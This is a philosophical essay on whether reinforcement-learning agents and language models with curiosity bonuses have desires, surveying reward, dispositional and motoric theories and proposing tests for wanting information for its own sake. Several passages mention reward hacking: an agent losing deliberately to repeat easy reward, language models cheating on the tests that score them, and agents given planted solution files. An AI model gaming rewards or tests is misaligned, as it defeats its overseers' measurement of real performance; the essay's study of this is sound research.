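Timothy Schroeder set out this theory, which philosophers call the reward theory of desire, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Most rival theories explain desire by its connection with action, pleasure or judgments about what is good, whereas Schroeder explains it by a kind of learning. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing "to drive reward-based learning".

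In the technical sense used here, anything is a reward for a creature if getting it triggers this kind of learning, even if the creature made no effort to earn it. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan's partner moves towards him, he steps back in time, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step back next time, the smile was a reward, so he wanted it. He probably wanted it as a sign of his partner's approval, which he wants intrinsically.

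Schroeder bases the theory on neuroscience, not on the everyday meaning of "desire". He argues that a single dopamine-releasing system in the brain is a shared cause of the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts we associate with desire. In his view, the system's own output is a learning signal. He concludes that desires belong to a learning mechanism and could exist without their usual effects on action and feeling.

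People keep their desires while they are asleep, so a desire can't be a momentary reward signal. Schroeder identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement in the brain through which representing a certain thing would help trigger that signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch even when the bulb is off.

The theory also distinguishes ends from means. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Three Faces of Desire*, we desire a thing intrinsically if representations of it can keep producing reward signals without staying associated with anything else. If smiles stopped indicating approval and soon stopped producing reward signals in Juan, he never wanted them as an end.

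### Applying the theory to an agent with a bonus

Pober's description of the brain's reward system paraphrases a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, so the theory is easy to apply to an AI agent. Take an agent with the random-network bonus, standing in a corridor from which it has learned to expect a total reward of 0.2. It opens a door and sees an unfamiliar room. In a simplified version, the program then does four things:

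- It measures how badly one network predicts the other's output for the new screen, and turns the error into a bonus of, say, 0.6.
- It adds the task reward, which is 0 here.
- It compares the outcome with what it expected. If the new room has an estimated value of 0 so far, the difference is 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.4.
- Because the difference is positive, it raises its estimate for the corridor and makes the agent more likely to open that door again.

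An unfamiliar screen has therefore driven reward-based learning. It would have done so even if opening doors never earned points, because the formula for the bonus doesn't include points. So on the reward theory, the agent's desire for unfamiliar screens is intrinsic.

Different bonuses would give an agent different desires. An agent with a prediction-error bonus would want surprise, and only an agent with an information-gain bonus would want something like information. An agent's interest in a particular room is a realizer desire, meaning a desire for one instance of something it wants more generally, like a birdwatcher's wish to identify one bird. The agent can lose interest in the room and still want to see unfamiliar screens.

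A sceptic may doubt that the program represents anything, since a thermometer's reading also varies with the temperature, and a thermometer has no desires. Schroeder requires a representational system to be able to misrepresent the world. The random-network program arguably meets this requirement, since the second network might happen to predict the first one well on a screen the agent has never seen, and the program would then treat a new screen as an old one. Whether this is a real mistake or only a failure to do what the designers wanted depends on what gives the program's numbers their meaning, which philosophers dispute.

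### Objections to the theory

The most obvious objection is that the theory attributes desires to things that seem unable to have any. On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could want sunny days, so long as representations of sunshine drove its learning. Schroeder's supporters can reply that everyday ideas about a thing don't settle its nature. People once classified whales as fish because they look and swim like fish, but biologists found that they are mammals.

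An AI agent with a bonus acts on what it learns, so it is less strange than the motionless sun-lover. But nobody has shown that it feels anything, so it lacks one of the three "faces" in Schroeder's title. The argument from neuroscience concerns a system that causes action, pleasure and attention together in people and other animals. Someone could accept that desire in us is this system and still doubt that a program has desires when it shares only the system's way of learning.

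A more damaging criticism, made in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that Schroeder conflates two senses of "reward". Psychologists use the word for anything that reinforces behaviour, but in ordinary speech a reward is something a person wants and receives for work or merit. If the two senses were the same, a theory of reinforcement would explain what it is to get something we want, and so what wanting is. Otherwise, it may explain only how behaviour changes.

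Schroeder can drop the appeal to ordinary language and rely on the claim that the dopamine system is the common cause of desire's familiar effects. But the neuroscience complicates this claim. According to the review, dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and 14% of them fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain. Pober adds that scientists have questioned whether the circuits Schroeder identified compute reward at all.

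The theory also has some odd implications for people. Because a desire for food comes and goes with appetite, Schroeder treats it as instrumental to an unconscious intrinsic desire to keep blood sugar and other quantities at their proper levels. The reviewer doubts that this is all a hungry child intrinsically wants when she reaches for a bread roll. Most people would say that she wants the roll, and that the function of her hunger is to keep her blood sugar steady.

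### Getting a reward and expecting one

Arpaly and Schroeder locate desires in the part of the reward system that tracks the reward a creature is receiving. Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks they are in the part that tracks the reward the creature expects.

Pober gives two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she had wanted frog legs all along, or at least had wanted something that frog legs turned out to be. Homer buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it. But it is too sweet and he gets no reward from it, so on the original theory he didn't want it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate bar and that Marge came to want frog legs after tasting them.

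He also argues that a desire must be active before people get what they want, because it causes them to go and get it. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light came on. At first their dopamine cells responded to the juice, but later the cells responded to the light. Only the expectation of juice came early enough to explain why the monkeys pressed the lever.

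Arpaly and Schroeder considered treating expectations of reward as desires but rejected the idea because expectations are predictions, which, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that the same content can serve as a belief or as a desire. A person who believes it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow should change her mind if she wakes to clouds. If she only wants it to be sunny, she should use a weather machine, if she has one. In his view, beliefs and desires differ in how we use their content, so a prediction of reward could also be a desire.

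The disagreement matters for an AI agent because the bonus formula supplies reward and the value function predicts it. At the start of training, an agent has a bonus formula but has not learned what leads to novelty. Arpaly and Schroeder's version implies that the agent already wants novelty, while Pober's implies that it will come to want it. Pober seems closer to the truth, because the agent's actions are still random at that point and it is hard to see what a desire would add.

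But the value function looks more like a set of beliefs than Pober's reply suggests. Nagel, who draws on Julia Haas's guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers, thinks a fully trained agent's estimates amount to knowledge, because their truth keeps them stable. The estimates represent how much reward an action leads to. In some agents they are also used to select the action, which gives them the second role that Pober needs, but in others, such as the random-network agent, they are not.

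### One value estimate or two

Suppose an agent has learned that two doors are each worth 0.6. Behind one is a coin that earns points, and behind the other is a room it has rarely seen. If the program trains one value function on the sum of task reward and bonus, it stores 0.6 for both doors. The number doesn't record that one of them is valuable only because of the bonus. (The network may still represent coins and unfamiliar rooms differently in its inner layers.)

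Burda and colleagues gave their random-network agent two estimates, one for future task reward and one for future bonus, and added them:

V = V_E + V_I.

V_E (extrinsic) is 0.6 for the door with the coin and 0 for the other door. V_I (intrinsic) is 0 for the door with the coin and 0.6 for the other.

They did this for practical reasons. They wanted task rewards to stop counting when a game ended, since otherwise the agent might collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately lose, and repeat this forever. But they wanted the bonus to carry on across games. In their example, Alice tries a dangerous jump to reach what may be a secret room. If losing the game meant that none of her future curiosity counted, she would be too cautious to try. Two estimates also let them give the two kinds of reward different discount factors.

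The bonus also worked without a separate estimate for each kind of reward. When Burda and colleagues made both kinds of reward stop at the end of a game, an agent with one estimate did slightly better than an agent with two, which surprised them. They used two in all their later experiments because they needed separate estimates to treat the rewards differently.

The separate estimates do let an observer see which kind of reward the agent expects. Burda and colleagues could tell from the estimate of future task reward that the agent had usually run out of reliable points by the time it began jumping over the skull. With a single estimate, they would have seen only that it expected some reward from jumping.

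There are two reasons to doubt that desires are entries in the value function. First, the agent with two estimates would then have separate desires for points and novelty, while the agent with one might have only a single desire for a mixture. Whether to use one estimate or two seems too small a design choice to settle what an agent desires. Second, the finished policy picks actions without using value estimates. Burda and colleagues trained it with an algorithm called PPO, which uses those estimates only during training, to judge which actions went better than expected. Deleting V_I after training would therefore not change what the agent does.

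### Turner's argument about reward

If the policy is what acts, perhaps we should ask what it pursues. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we can't infer this from the reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If designers reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Turner thinks trained agents generally won't be reward optimizers.

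Turner argues from how reward is used in training. After the agent acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, strengthening or weakening whatever led to the action. The reward need not be an input to the policy. An agent that learned to eat pizza may have learned to respond to the look of pizza without representing reward at all. In Turner's view, reward shapes an agent's thinking but doesn't describe what the agent thinks is good.

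This doesn't directly contradict the reward theory. Schroeder said that Juan wants the approval that produces a dopamine signal, not the signal itself, just as an agent might want pizza and not the reward for eating it. But the same reasoning makes it doubtful that a policy pursues whatever its designers rewarded. In a game where unfamiliar rooms lie behind doors, a novelty bonus strengthens anything that gets the agent through doors. The resulting policy might seek novelty, or it might just go through doors, including those that lead to rooms it already knows.

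Critics reply that Turner's argument covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest examples are programs that plan. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, and it searches for moves it predicts will win. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird also planned its moves towards rewards it predicted, including the one for neglected actions. Critics also point to language models that cheat on the tests that score them, though such a model might be trying to pass the test without caring about the reward for passing.

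In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to agents that learn a policy directly from reward, without a model of their surroundings, and he gave PPO as an example. His argument applies to Burda and colleagues' agent, but not to the bird. The bonus is a good guide to what an agent like the bird pursues, but to know what a PPO agent pursues, we have to find out what its policy learned to respond to.

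### When the bonus fades or stops

Designers usually want a finished agent to do its task, so the bonus may play no part once the agent is in use. Its exploration then depends on whether it is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that if an agent's training has an end, the agent goes on acting on what it has learned after it stops learning from feedback. People keep learning from feedback while they act on what they have already learned.

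If learning continues without the bonus, the agent is in Homer's position, expecting reward from unfamiliar rooms and not getting it. The negative errors lower its estimates, so exploring should decline unless it also earns task reward. Something similar happens when a bonus fades by itself. Burda and colleagues' agents with no task reward stopped using the game's objects once doing so had become routine. Burda and colleagues suggest that when agents received both kinds of reward, task reward helped preserve useful behaviour.

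If learning stops, the network keeps assigning the same probabilities to actions for any given input, even if the bonus formula is removed. The agent therefore keeps exploring, at least in situations like those in training.

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with only a curiosity bonus, then ran it on other levels without further learning. It got surprisingly far on the third level, which has new obstacles and enemies but looks like the first. It did badly on the second, which is set at night. When they let the agent keep learning from the bonus on the third level, it did worse than it had without further learning. It reached a point it could not get past, and everything before that point had become familiar. With almost no bonus to learn from, its policy gradually deteriorated, which the researchers compared to boredom.

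The frozen agent didn't need a bonus to keep going. The night level was the newer of the two, so the agent's failure there may be a sign that it had learned to move through levels that look a certain way rather than to seek what is new. But a person who wanted to explore might also fail in a place where she couldn't recognise the obstacles. Pathak and colleagues were testing how well the agent's behaviour transferred, and we can't tell from the distance it covered which explanation is right.

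### Desires as dispositions

The most widely held theory of desire defines desires in terms of what an agent is disposed to do. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that anyone disposed to stutter desires to stutter, so most defenders add a reference to belief. On their version, a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. Pineda-Oliva defends a view of this kind in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*.

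On this theory, freezing a trained network and discarding the bonus can't remove a desire, because the agent is still disposed to do all the same things. But the agent may never have had a desire for novelty. A policy that goes through any door on its screen has a disposition like the stutter. To desire novelty, a policy would have to look for it in whatever way its current information favours, for example by ignoring the doors when something unfamiliar is in the room. A frozen policy with a memory can sometimes do this, because it can keep track of where it has been.

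The philosopher Warren Quinn doubted that even a strong disposition to do something amounts to a desire to do it. He imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it, doesn't want to hear anything and can give no reason for doing it. Quinn thought the man has no desire to turn on radios. An agent that only opens doors seems much like him. The reward theory can explain what the man lacks, since nothing in the story implies that a radio coming on acts as a reward for him. But Pober notes that we could add this to the story, and it is unclear whether the man would then want radios on in any fuller sense.

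Other philosophers hold a holistic view, on which a desire is any state with enough of the usual features, such as moving a creature to act, pleasing it when satisfied and drawing its attention. An agent with a bonus has some of these features. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model of their surroundings to plan ahead can act for reasons. If he is right, planning agents are better candidates for having desires than a network that has stopped learning and only reacts, though this kind of agency doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

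### Carruthers on curiosity

Peter Carruthers explains curiosity without assuming that a curious creature wants knowledge, as many philosophers think it does. Wanting knowledge seems to require the ability to represent one's own mind, and it is controversial whether even monkeys can do this. Carruthers earlier proposed that a curious animal instead has a desire-like attitude towards a question, such as who will win a fight. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* drops the question too, and proposes that curiosity begins with a signal in the brain that the animal is ignorant of something that matters to it. The signal directly produces an urge to look, sniff or approach, makes these actions seem attractive, and makes the resulting learning rewarding.

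For example, a chimpanzee who hears the top male threaten a youngster can predict the winner and soon loses interest. When the second-ranking male threatens the top male, she can't predict who will win, so she watches. She doesn't have to think about her own ignorance or want knowledge as such, just as a hungry animal can want to eat the food in front of it without wanting nutrients.

An exploration bonus reproduces much of this. The second network's prediction error is a signal of ignorance, and the bonus makes reducing that ignorance rewarding. But the chimpanzee's signal makes her look up now, while the standard design sends the error only to the learning algorithm, where it affects what the agent does later. The policy receives the screen but no measure of how unfamiliar it is. The theory also requires that the actions seem good or bad to the animal. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a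 philosophy blog, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the brain's response to sugar and fat in the gut. So even if the program has no conscious feelings, that alone wouldn't rule out curiosity of this kind.

Carruthers also distinguishes curiosity from ordinary instrumental inquiry. In a passage that Nagel quotes, he says that people assess curious questions against long-standing interests and values, and instrumental questions against current goals. By this standard, a bonus that stays the same from task to task resembles a standing interest. Nagel objects that Carruthers's distinction makes curiosity a diluted version of ordinary inquiry. The distinction also doesn't match the one between wanting information for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. An investor may follow interest rates for thirty years purely to make money, and a person may suddenly want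 to know, for no further reason, what is making a noise in the attic.

### Three agents

The theories disagree most clearly about what happens when the bonus is gone. The table covers an agent that is still learning with a bonus, one whose designers have removed the bonus and frozen the policy, and one that explores although it has only ever received task reward. The question is whether the first two have an intrinsic desire for what the bonus rewards, and whether the third has an intrinsic desire for information.

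| Theory | Bonus active | Bonus removed, policy frozen | No bonus ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward theory (Schroeder, Arpaly) | Yes | No | Not at first, though it could acquire one |
| Pober's version | Yes, once it has learned what leads to the reward | Perhaps, if it keeps its estimates and could learn from them again | Not at first, though it could acquire one |
| Dispositional theory | Only if it seeks novelty flexibly and not just for the task | The same answer as before the bonus was removed | Only if it seeks information beyond what it believes serves the task |
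| Motoric theory | In part, since learning is rewarding but ignorance doesn't prompt action directly | No, because learning is no longer rewarding | No, if only the task is rewarding |

In the last column, the two reward theories leave room for a new desire because Schroeder thinks people acquire intrinsic desires by association. A baby wants to be fed and dry, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both, so in time her presence becomes rewarding in itself. An agent that keeps getting task reward after it learns something might likewise come to treat learning as a reward. In ordinary algorithms, though, informative situations become less valuable again once they stop leading to task reward. The desire would therefore remain instrumental unless training also built a separate source of reward into the agent.

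In the middle column, Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that the frozen agent explores without wanting what it finds. They already say something like this about addiction. They think drugs inflate an addict's expectation of reward, so that his motivation to take the drug exceeds his intrinsic desire for it. Pober disagrees about the addict because he locates desire in the expectation. The frozen PPO agent is a harder case for both views, since its policy would keep exploring even without any expectation of reward.

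The case that an agent has a desire seems strongest when the bonus is active and the agent has learned to use various means to seek what the bonus rewards. The bonus then explains why the agent keeps seeking novelty, and the agent's flexibility makes it reasonable to say it is pursuing something. A bonus formula from which the agent has not yet learned anything, or a habit of opening doors, is much weaker evidence.

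### Why it matters for welfare

Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the usual version, she has to actually get it. If someone tricks her into believing she has won an Olympic medal, her desire for the medal remains unsatisfied, however happy she is. Satisfaction in this sense is not a feeling, so if a bonus is a desire, finding an unfamiliar room might make an agent better off even if it feels nothing.

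The choice of theory would then affect how designers could affect an agent's welfare. On the reward theory, removing the bonus removes the desire, so the desire can't go unsatisfied. On a dispositional theory, a frozen agent that really seeks novelty would still want it, and putting it to work in a building it already knows would leave that desire unsatisfied. An agent that wanted surprise would get plenty of it from a noisy TV. Philosophers who think welfare requires pleasure would deny that any of this affects the welfare of an agent that feels nothing. Others count only the desires a person would keep after careful reflection on the facts, a test that is hard to apply to an agent that can't reflect.

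## How could one test whether an AI system wants information for itself?

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, but on most theories an agent that wants information for its own sake should sometimes look for information it can't use. Experimenters have tested people and starlings by making information useless, and they could do the same with AI agents. They can also wipe a program's memory or switch off its exploration bonus, which they can't do with a starling.

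### Selling useless information

One test is to offer an agent information it can't use and charge for it. Suppose a language model has 100 credits and instructions to finish with as many as possible. The experimenter has already flipped a coin and will add 20 credits at the end if it landed heads. The model can spend 2 credits to see the result now. Knowing the result won't help it earn more credits, so a model that wants only credits should refuse.

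If the model pays, the experimenter should next offer it a string of random letters at the same price. A model that buys the letters as readily may simply accept whatever it is offered. The model may also have paid for the coin result because it wrongly thought it could use the information. To check, the experimenter can first have it work out what it would do after heads and after tails. If the model still pays for the result, refuses the letters and buys less as the price rises, that is stronger evidence that it wants the information for itself.

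The model also has to give up something that matters to it in exchange for the information. Credits in a prompt may be worth nothing to it, so a better test would use something it needs for its task, such as one of a limited number of searches.

Apparently nobody has published a test like this on a language model. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) comes close with CuriosiTree, a method in which a model chooses among sources of information that cost different amounts. But the model needs the information for an estimate it has to make, so it has an ordinary instrumental reason to acquire it. The designers also built the trade-off between information and cost into the method.

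### One pull left

On the last pull of our lever problem, an agent that wants only payouts should take the certain 0.5 over the unknown lever's average of 0.3. The first pull of the unknown lever yields 0.88 bits of information on average, so if the agent values information for itself at *w* per bit, it should try the unknown lever when

0.3 + 0.88*w* > 0.5, which means *w* > 0.23 or so.

An agent with a weaker desire for information would take the 0.5 and appear to have no such desire. The experimenter can detect weaker desires by lowering the known payout. If the payout is 0.31, the agent will try the other lever for any *w* above about 0.011.

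An agent may also pull the unknown lever because it doesn't know that this is the last pull, or because its choices are partly random, as in Thompson sampling. The experimenter can control for this by hiding the result on some trials. An agent that pulls the unknown lever just as often when the result is hidden isn't pulling it to learn the result.

It is hard to give a language model a last step after which information has no use, because the user may read what the model found or another agent may use its notes. The experimenter can tell the model that nobody will see its findings or notes, but the model may not believe it.

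Rentschler and Roberts came close to this test when they replaced the levers after every pull, but the agent's scores can't show whether it kept exploring.

### Equal pay, different lessons

An experimenter can test this without making the agent give anything up, by offering it two options with the same task value, only one of which teaches it anything. Amayuelas and colleagues propose this test for language agents but haven't run it.

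One could give an agent two buttons that each always pay 0.5. The first also shows the next digit of a repeating five-digit code, and the second shows a random digit. An agent that wants only payouts should be indifferent. One that wants to learn should press the first button until it knows the code. One that wants surprise should come to prefer the second, because it can never predict those digits. The payouts are fixed because, if one button instead paid 1 or 0 with equal chance, an agent might choose it out of a taste for gambling.

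With language models, it is harder to be sure that two options have the same value. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked 11 models whether arguments were worth pursuing for a stated objective. They paired 142 arguments with 71 objectives, and the correlations between models were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. One argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to reach a majority. When the objective concerned opposing collectivism, three models gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.97, while three others gave it about zero.

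A model may rate two facts as differently useful even if the experimenter thinks both are equally useless, so she should measure the model's estimates first. De Lima and Yang measured only such estimates, and didn't make the models give up anything for the information.

### Switching off the bonus

In the second part of the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, if the agent prefers the informative option, the experimenter removes the bonus that rewards learning and checks whether the preference disappears. In the dependence test, the experimenter instead makes the information useless without changing the agent's program. If the preference persists when the information is useless but disappears when the bonus is removed, it depends on the bonus and not on the task.

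But the result depends on how the agent works. A planning agent that calculates the expected bonus before each choice should change its behaviour immediately. An agent that is still learning should change gradually, and a frozen policy, like the one in Pathak and colleagues' Mario experiment, should not change at all.

If the preference remains after the curiosity bonus is switched off, the bonus may still have caused it during training. Most language models can't be tested this way because they have no separate curiosity signal to switch off.

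### Habit and imitation

An agent may seek information it can't use because it was trained to search for information that helps with its tasks. Developers now train many language models to search. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of this training, describes some methods that reward a search for how much it helps with the task and others that reward it for how much information it yields. A model trained either way may keep searching when the results can't help.

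An experimenter could distinguish this habit from a desire by replacing the familiar search tool with an unfamiliar way to find the same information. A habit tied to the old tool should disappear, but an agent that wants the information should learn to use the new method.

Imitation is a harder problem. Language models learn from text written by curious people, very probably including reports of the experiments on people and pigeons. A model might pay to see the coin, or say it is very curious, because a person in its position would. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) partly guards against this by counting only questions, though a model can imitate those as easily as expressions of interest. For example, when told that football matches in Brazil have unique social rituals, a model scores for asking about them, but not for saying it is intrigued and then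 describing the singing and dancing itself.

Some developers train for curiosity directly. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of how it trains them to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit a trait, and further training favours the higher-ranked ones. Anthropic presented curiosity as part of an admirable character, not just as useful for tasks.

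Anthropic may therefore value the model's curiosity partly for its own sake, but here too the designers' purpose doesn't determine what the model wants. A model could learn to write replies that fit the description of a curious character without wanting to know anything.

The two buttons are a better test of such a model than the coin, because people have written little about which button a curious person would press. If the model still preferred the first button in many disguised versions of the test, imitation would be a less plausible explanation. On the dispositional theory, a model that flexibly sought information in all these situations might want information for itself, even if it first acquired that desire by imitation.

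### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas and colleagues set out four requirements for a curious agent, and a fifth for one that does open-ended research:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, which is the text a language model can take into account at one time.
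5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

They imagine two agents studying a new material, only the second of which is curious by their definition. The first thinks up many varied hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The second works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

The third requirement rules out agents that explore only for task reward, even an ideal planner that explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. Such a planner would have no preference between two options of equal task value, even if one would teach it much more. Testing for the third requirement is therefore close to testing whether the agent wants information beyond its uses.

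The fourth requirement is less relevant to that question. A man who can no longer form lasting memories may badly want to know what a letter says, even though he will forget it by evening.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language agents "explore stochastically". A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Its makers can have it answer more randomly, write many answers or look up documents, but the researchers think this only varies the output of the same fixed function and doesn't improve a model of the environment.

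They acknowledge that some systems built around language models do better. In one, WorldLLM, a language model writes hypotheses about how its environment behaves and revises them as results come in. The system gets no reward for completing a task, and chooses its actions using a signal such as how badly the hypotheses predict what happens. Its designers built in the preference for informative actions, so we don't need a behavioural test to discover that preference.

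For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, they suggest behavioural tests. Besides the test with matched options, they would have the agent predict the result of an action before taking it, then compare its later predictions with those of an agent that hadn't seen the same observations. They would also clear the agent's context, first leaving its stored notes in place and then deleting those too, to see whether it had kept what it learned. They haven't run any of these tests, and they say that until someone does, we should conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated. Their main claim, that current agents do not explore curiously, is stronger than that.

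### Can learning from context be curiosity?

The best reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models do learn while they are in use. As observations build up in the context, the model often predicts the next ones better, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some interpret it as a form of Bayesian inference.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy their first two requirements, but they argue that in-context learning alone doesn't make an agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. The first claim is about why the agent acts as it does, and the matched-options test could check it. The second is true of models without other storage.

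Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to build the missing part. They trained a network to predict observations from context, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a second network for choosing informative actions. If *x*ₜ is one observation and *x*ₖ a later one, the reward for *x*ₜ is

Σₖ [ log *p*(*x*ₖ given everything before it) − log *p*(*x*ₖ given the same record with *x*ₜ hidden) ].

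An observation therefore earns a reward if having seen it makes the later ones easier to predict.

In environments where one state leads to the next, the reward can go to observations that teach the agent nothing about how the environment works. Suppose a robot knows the layout of a building perfectly but sometimes slips. Seeing which room it is in now helps it predict which room it will be in next, so the observation earns a reward. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the frozen network's predictions equals the true information gain in every environment of this kind.

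The flaw disappears when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. In Mastermind, for example, the feedback depends only on the guess and the secret code. In such cases the average reward approaches the true information gain as the series of observations gets longer.

They tested this in Mastermind and two other environments. In one, the agent measured an unknown function at points it chose, and the measurements were much noisier on some squares of a checkerboard than on others. An agent rewarded for surprise was drawn to the noisy squares and learned less than one that chose at random. An agent with the new reward preferred the quiet squares and learned as well as one rewarded directly for predicting the function well.

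Elmoznino and colleagues trained small networks specifically to seek information. Their results show that in-context learning can provide a workable curiosity bonus in some environments, but not that ordinary language models are curious.

### A bonus for unusual answers

Some researchers have added what they call curiosity to the training of language models themselves. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few ways of reasoning, so Dai and colleagues gave a bonus for answers that the model itself found unlikely. For an answer of *T* tokens,

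*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log(probability the model gave each token),

and the total reward is

*r* + ω × min( |*r*|/κ, α*B* ),

where *r* is the reward for being right or wrong and α scales the bonus. Dividing by κ stops the bonus from outweighing *r*, and the designers lower the weight ω as training goes on.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, κ is 2, and the two weights are 1. The bonus is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.36 if it gave every token 0.7. A right answer then earns 1.11 in the first case and 1.36 in the second, while a wrong answer earns −0.89 or −0.64. So the total reward is highest for unusual right answers and lowest for confident mistakes. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

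Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus measures how varied the model's output is, not what the model finds out. A chemist paid extra for unusual hypotheses would have no extra reason to run the experiments. They accept that the bonus can be useful but deny that it is curiosity in the traditional sense.

The criticism applies less clearly to a second bonus that Dai and colleagues use. They train several estimates of how much reward an answer will earn, each on a different part of the data, and give the model extra reward for answers on which the estimates disagree. This bonus depends on uncertainty about how the checker will score an answer, which is outside the model. But it still rewards the model only for giving such answers in training, and need not make it want to know anything afterwards.

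### Agents that ignore what they find

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether language agents follow up unexpected information. In three sets of tasks, they placed the complete solution where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, the solution was usually in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, the help text listed a command that would return the solution. The table gives the range for three models.

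| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it tried to open or use the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Even under the best conditions Engländer and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ignored the solutions it found in most runs. They say this of agents in general, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models used about 63% of the solutions they came across.

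The agents may have left the solutions alone because they suspected a trap or thought that using them was cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another language model to check what the agents wrote in the three steps after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which one said it preferred its own approach. Usually the agent either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it and moved on. This makes deliberate refusal less likely, but training against cheating could make a model pass over answers without giving a reason.

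On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when the experimenters asked it, at the moment it discovered the solution, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. When they told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. It also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, and did so in only 11% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting.

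Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity". But the solution was extremely useful, so even an agent that cared only about its task had good reason to open the file. An agent that didn't open it failed to notice or use valuable information, which doesn't tell us whether it wants information for its own sake. We also can't infer a lack of desire from a failure to look, because these agents often failed to look even when looking would have helped with their task.

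### Recipes nobody had to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a game that 175 people had already played. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and tried to make it by picking two or four ingredients in the right order. The game then showed whether the recipe had worked. Afterwards, players took a surprise test on all the potions. The people got no extra pay for learning recipes.

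People chose the six potions almost equally often. They got the recipe right on 40% of turns during the game and 64% of the time in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse in the test, because they tended to repeat a recipe once they found one that worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Each model played 50 times, and runs of the same model varied much less than people did. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step, GPT-5 and Qwen3 remembered more in the test, but telling models to act like the human participants made little difference.

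Molinaro and colleagues compare repeating a known recipe to "reward hacking", getting a reward without doing what the designers wanted. The comparison seems harsh, because nobody had told the models to learn all the recipes. If a model interpreted its task as making potions successfully, it had good reason to repeat a recipe that worked.

The game comes closer than the planted solutions to testing interest in useless information, since players had no stated reason to learn a second recipe. But a recipe is useful to anyone who has chosen to make that potion. People may have wanted variety or a challenge, and Gemini may have treated learning everything as part of its task. An experimenter could separate these motives by offering to show players the recipe for a potion they could never make.

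### Questions and stated preferences

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four collections of conversations. It counted "What assumptions are you making?" as curious, but not "Would you like me to continue?" Curious questions made up 17% to 28% of the assistants' questions in each collection. In one collection, people wrote the assistant's replies, so that figure doesn't measure how often models ask curious questions.

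In most of the collections, users tended to reply with more curiosity after a curious question. Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" only for observable behaviour and don't attribute any inner state to the models. A good tutor also asks pupils what they are assuming, but usually knows the answer already and asks for their benefit.

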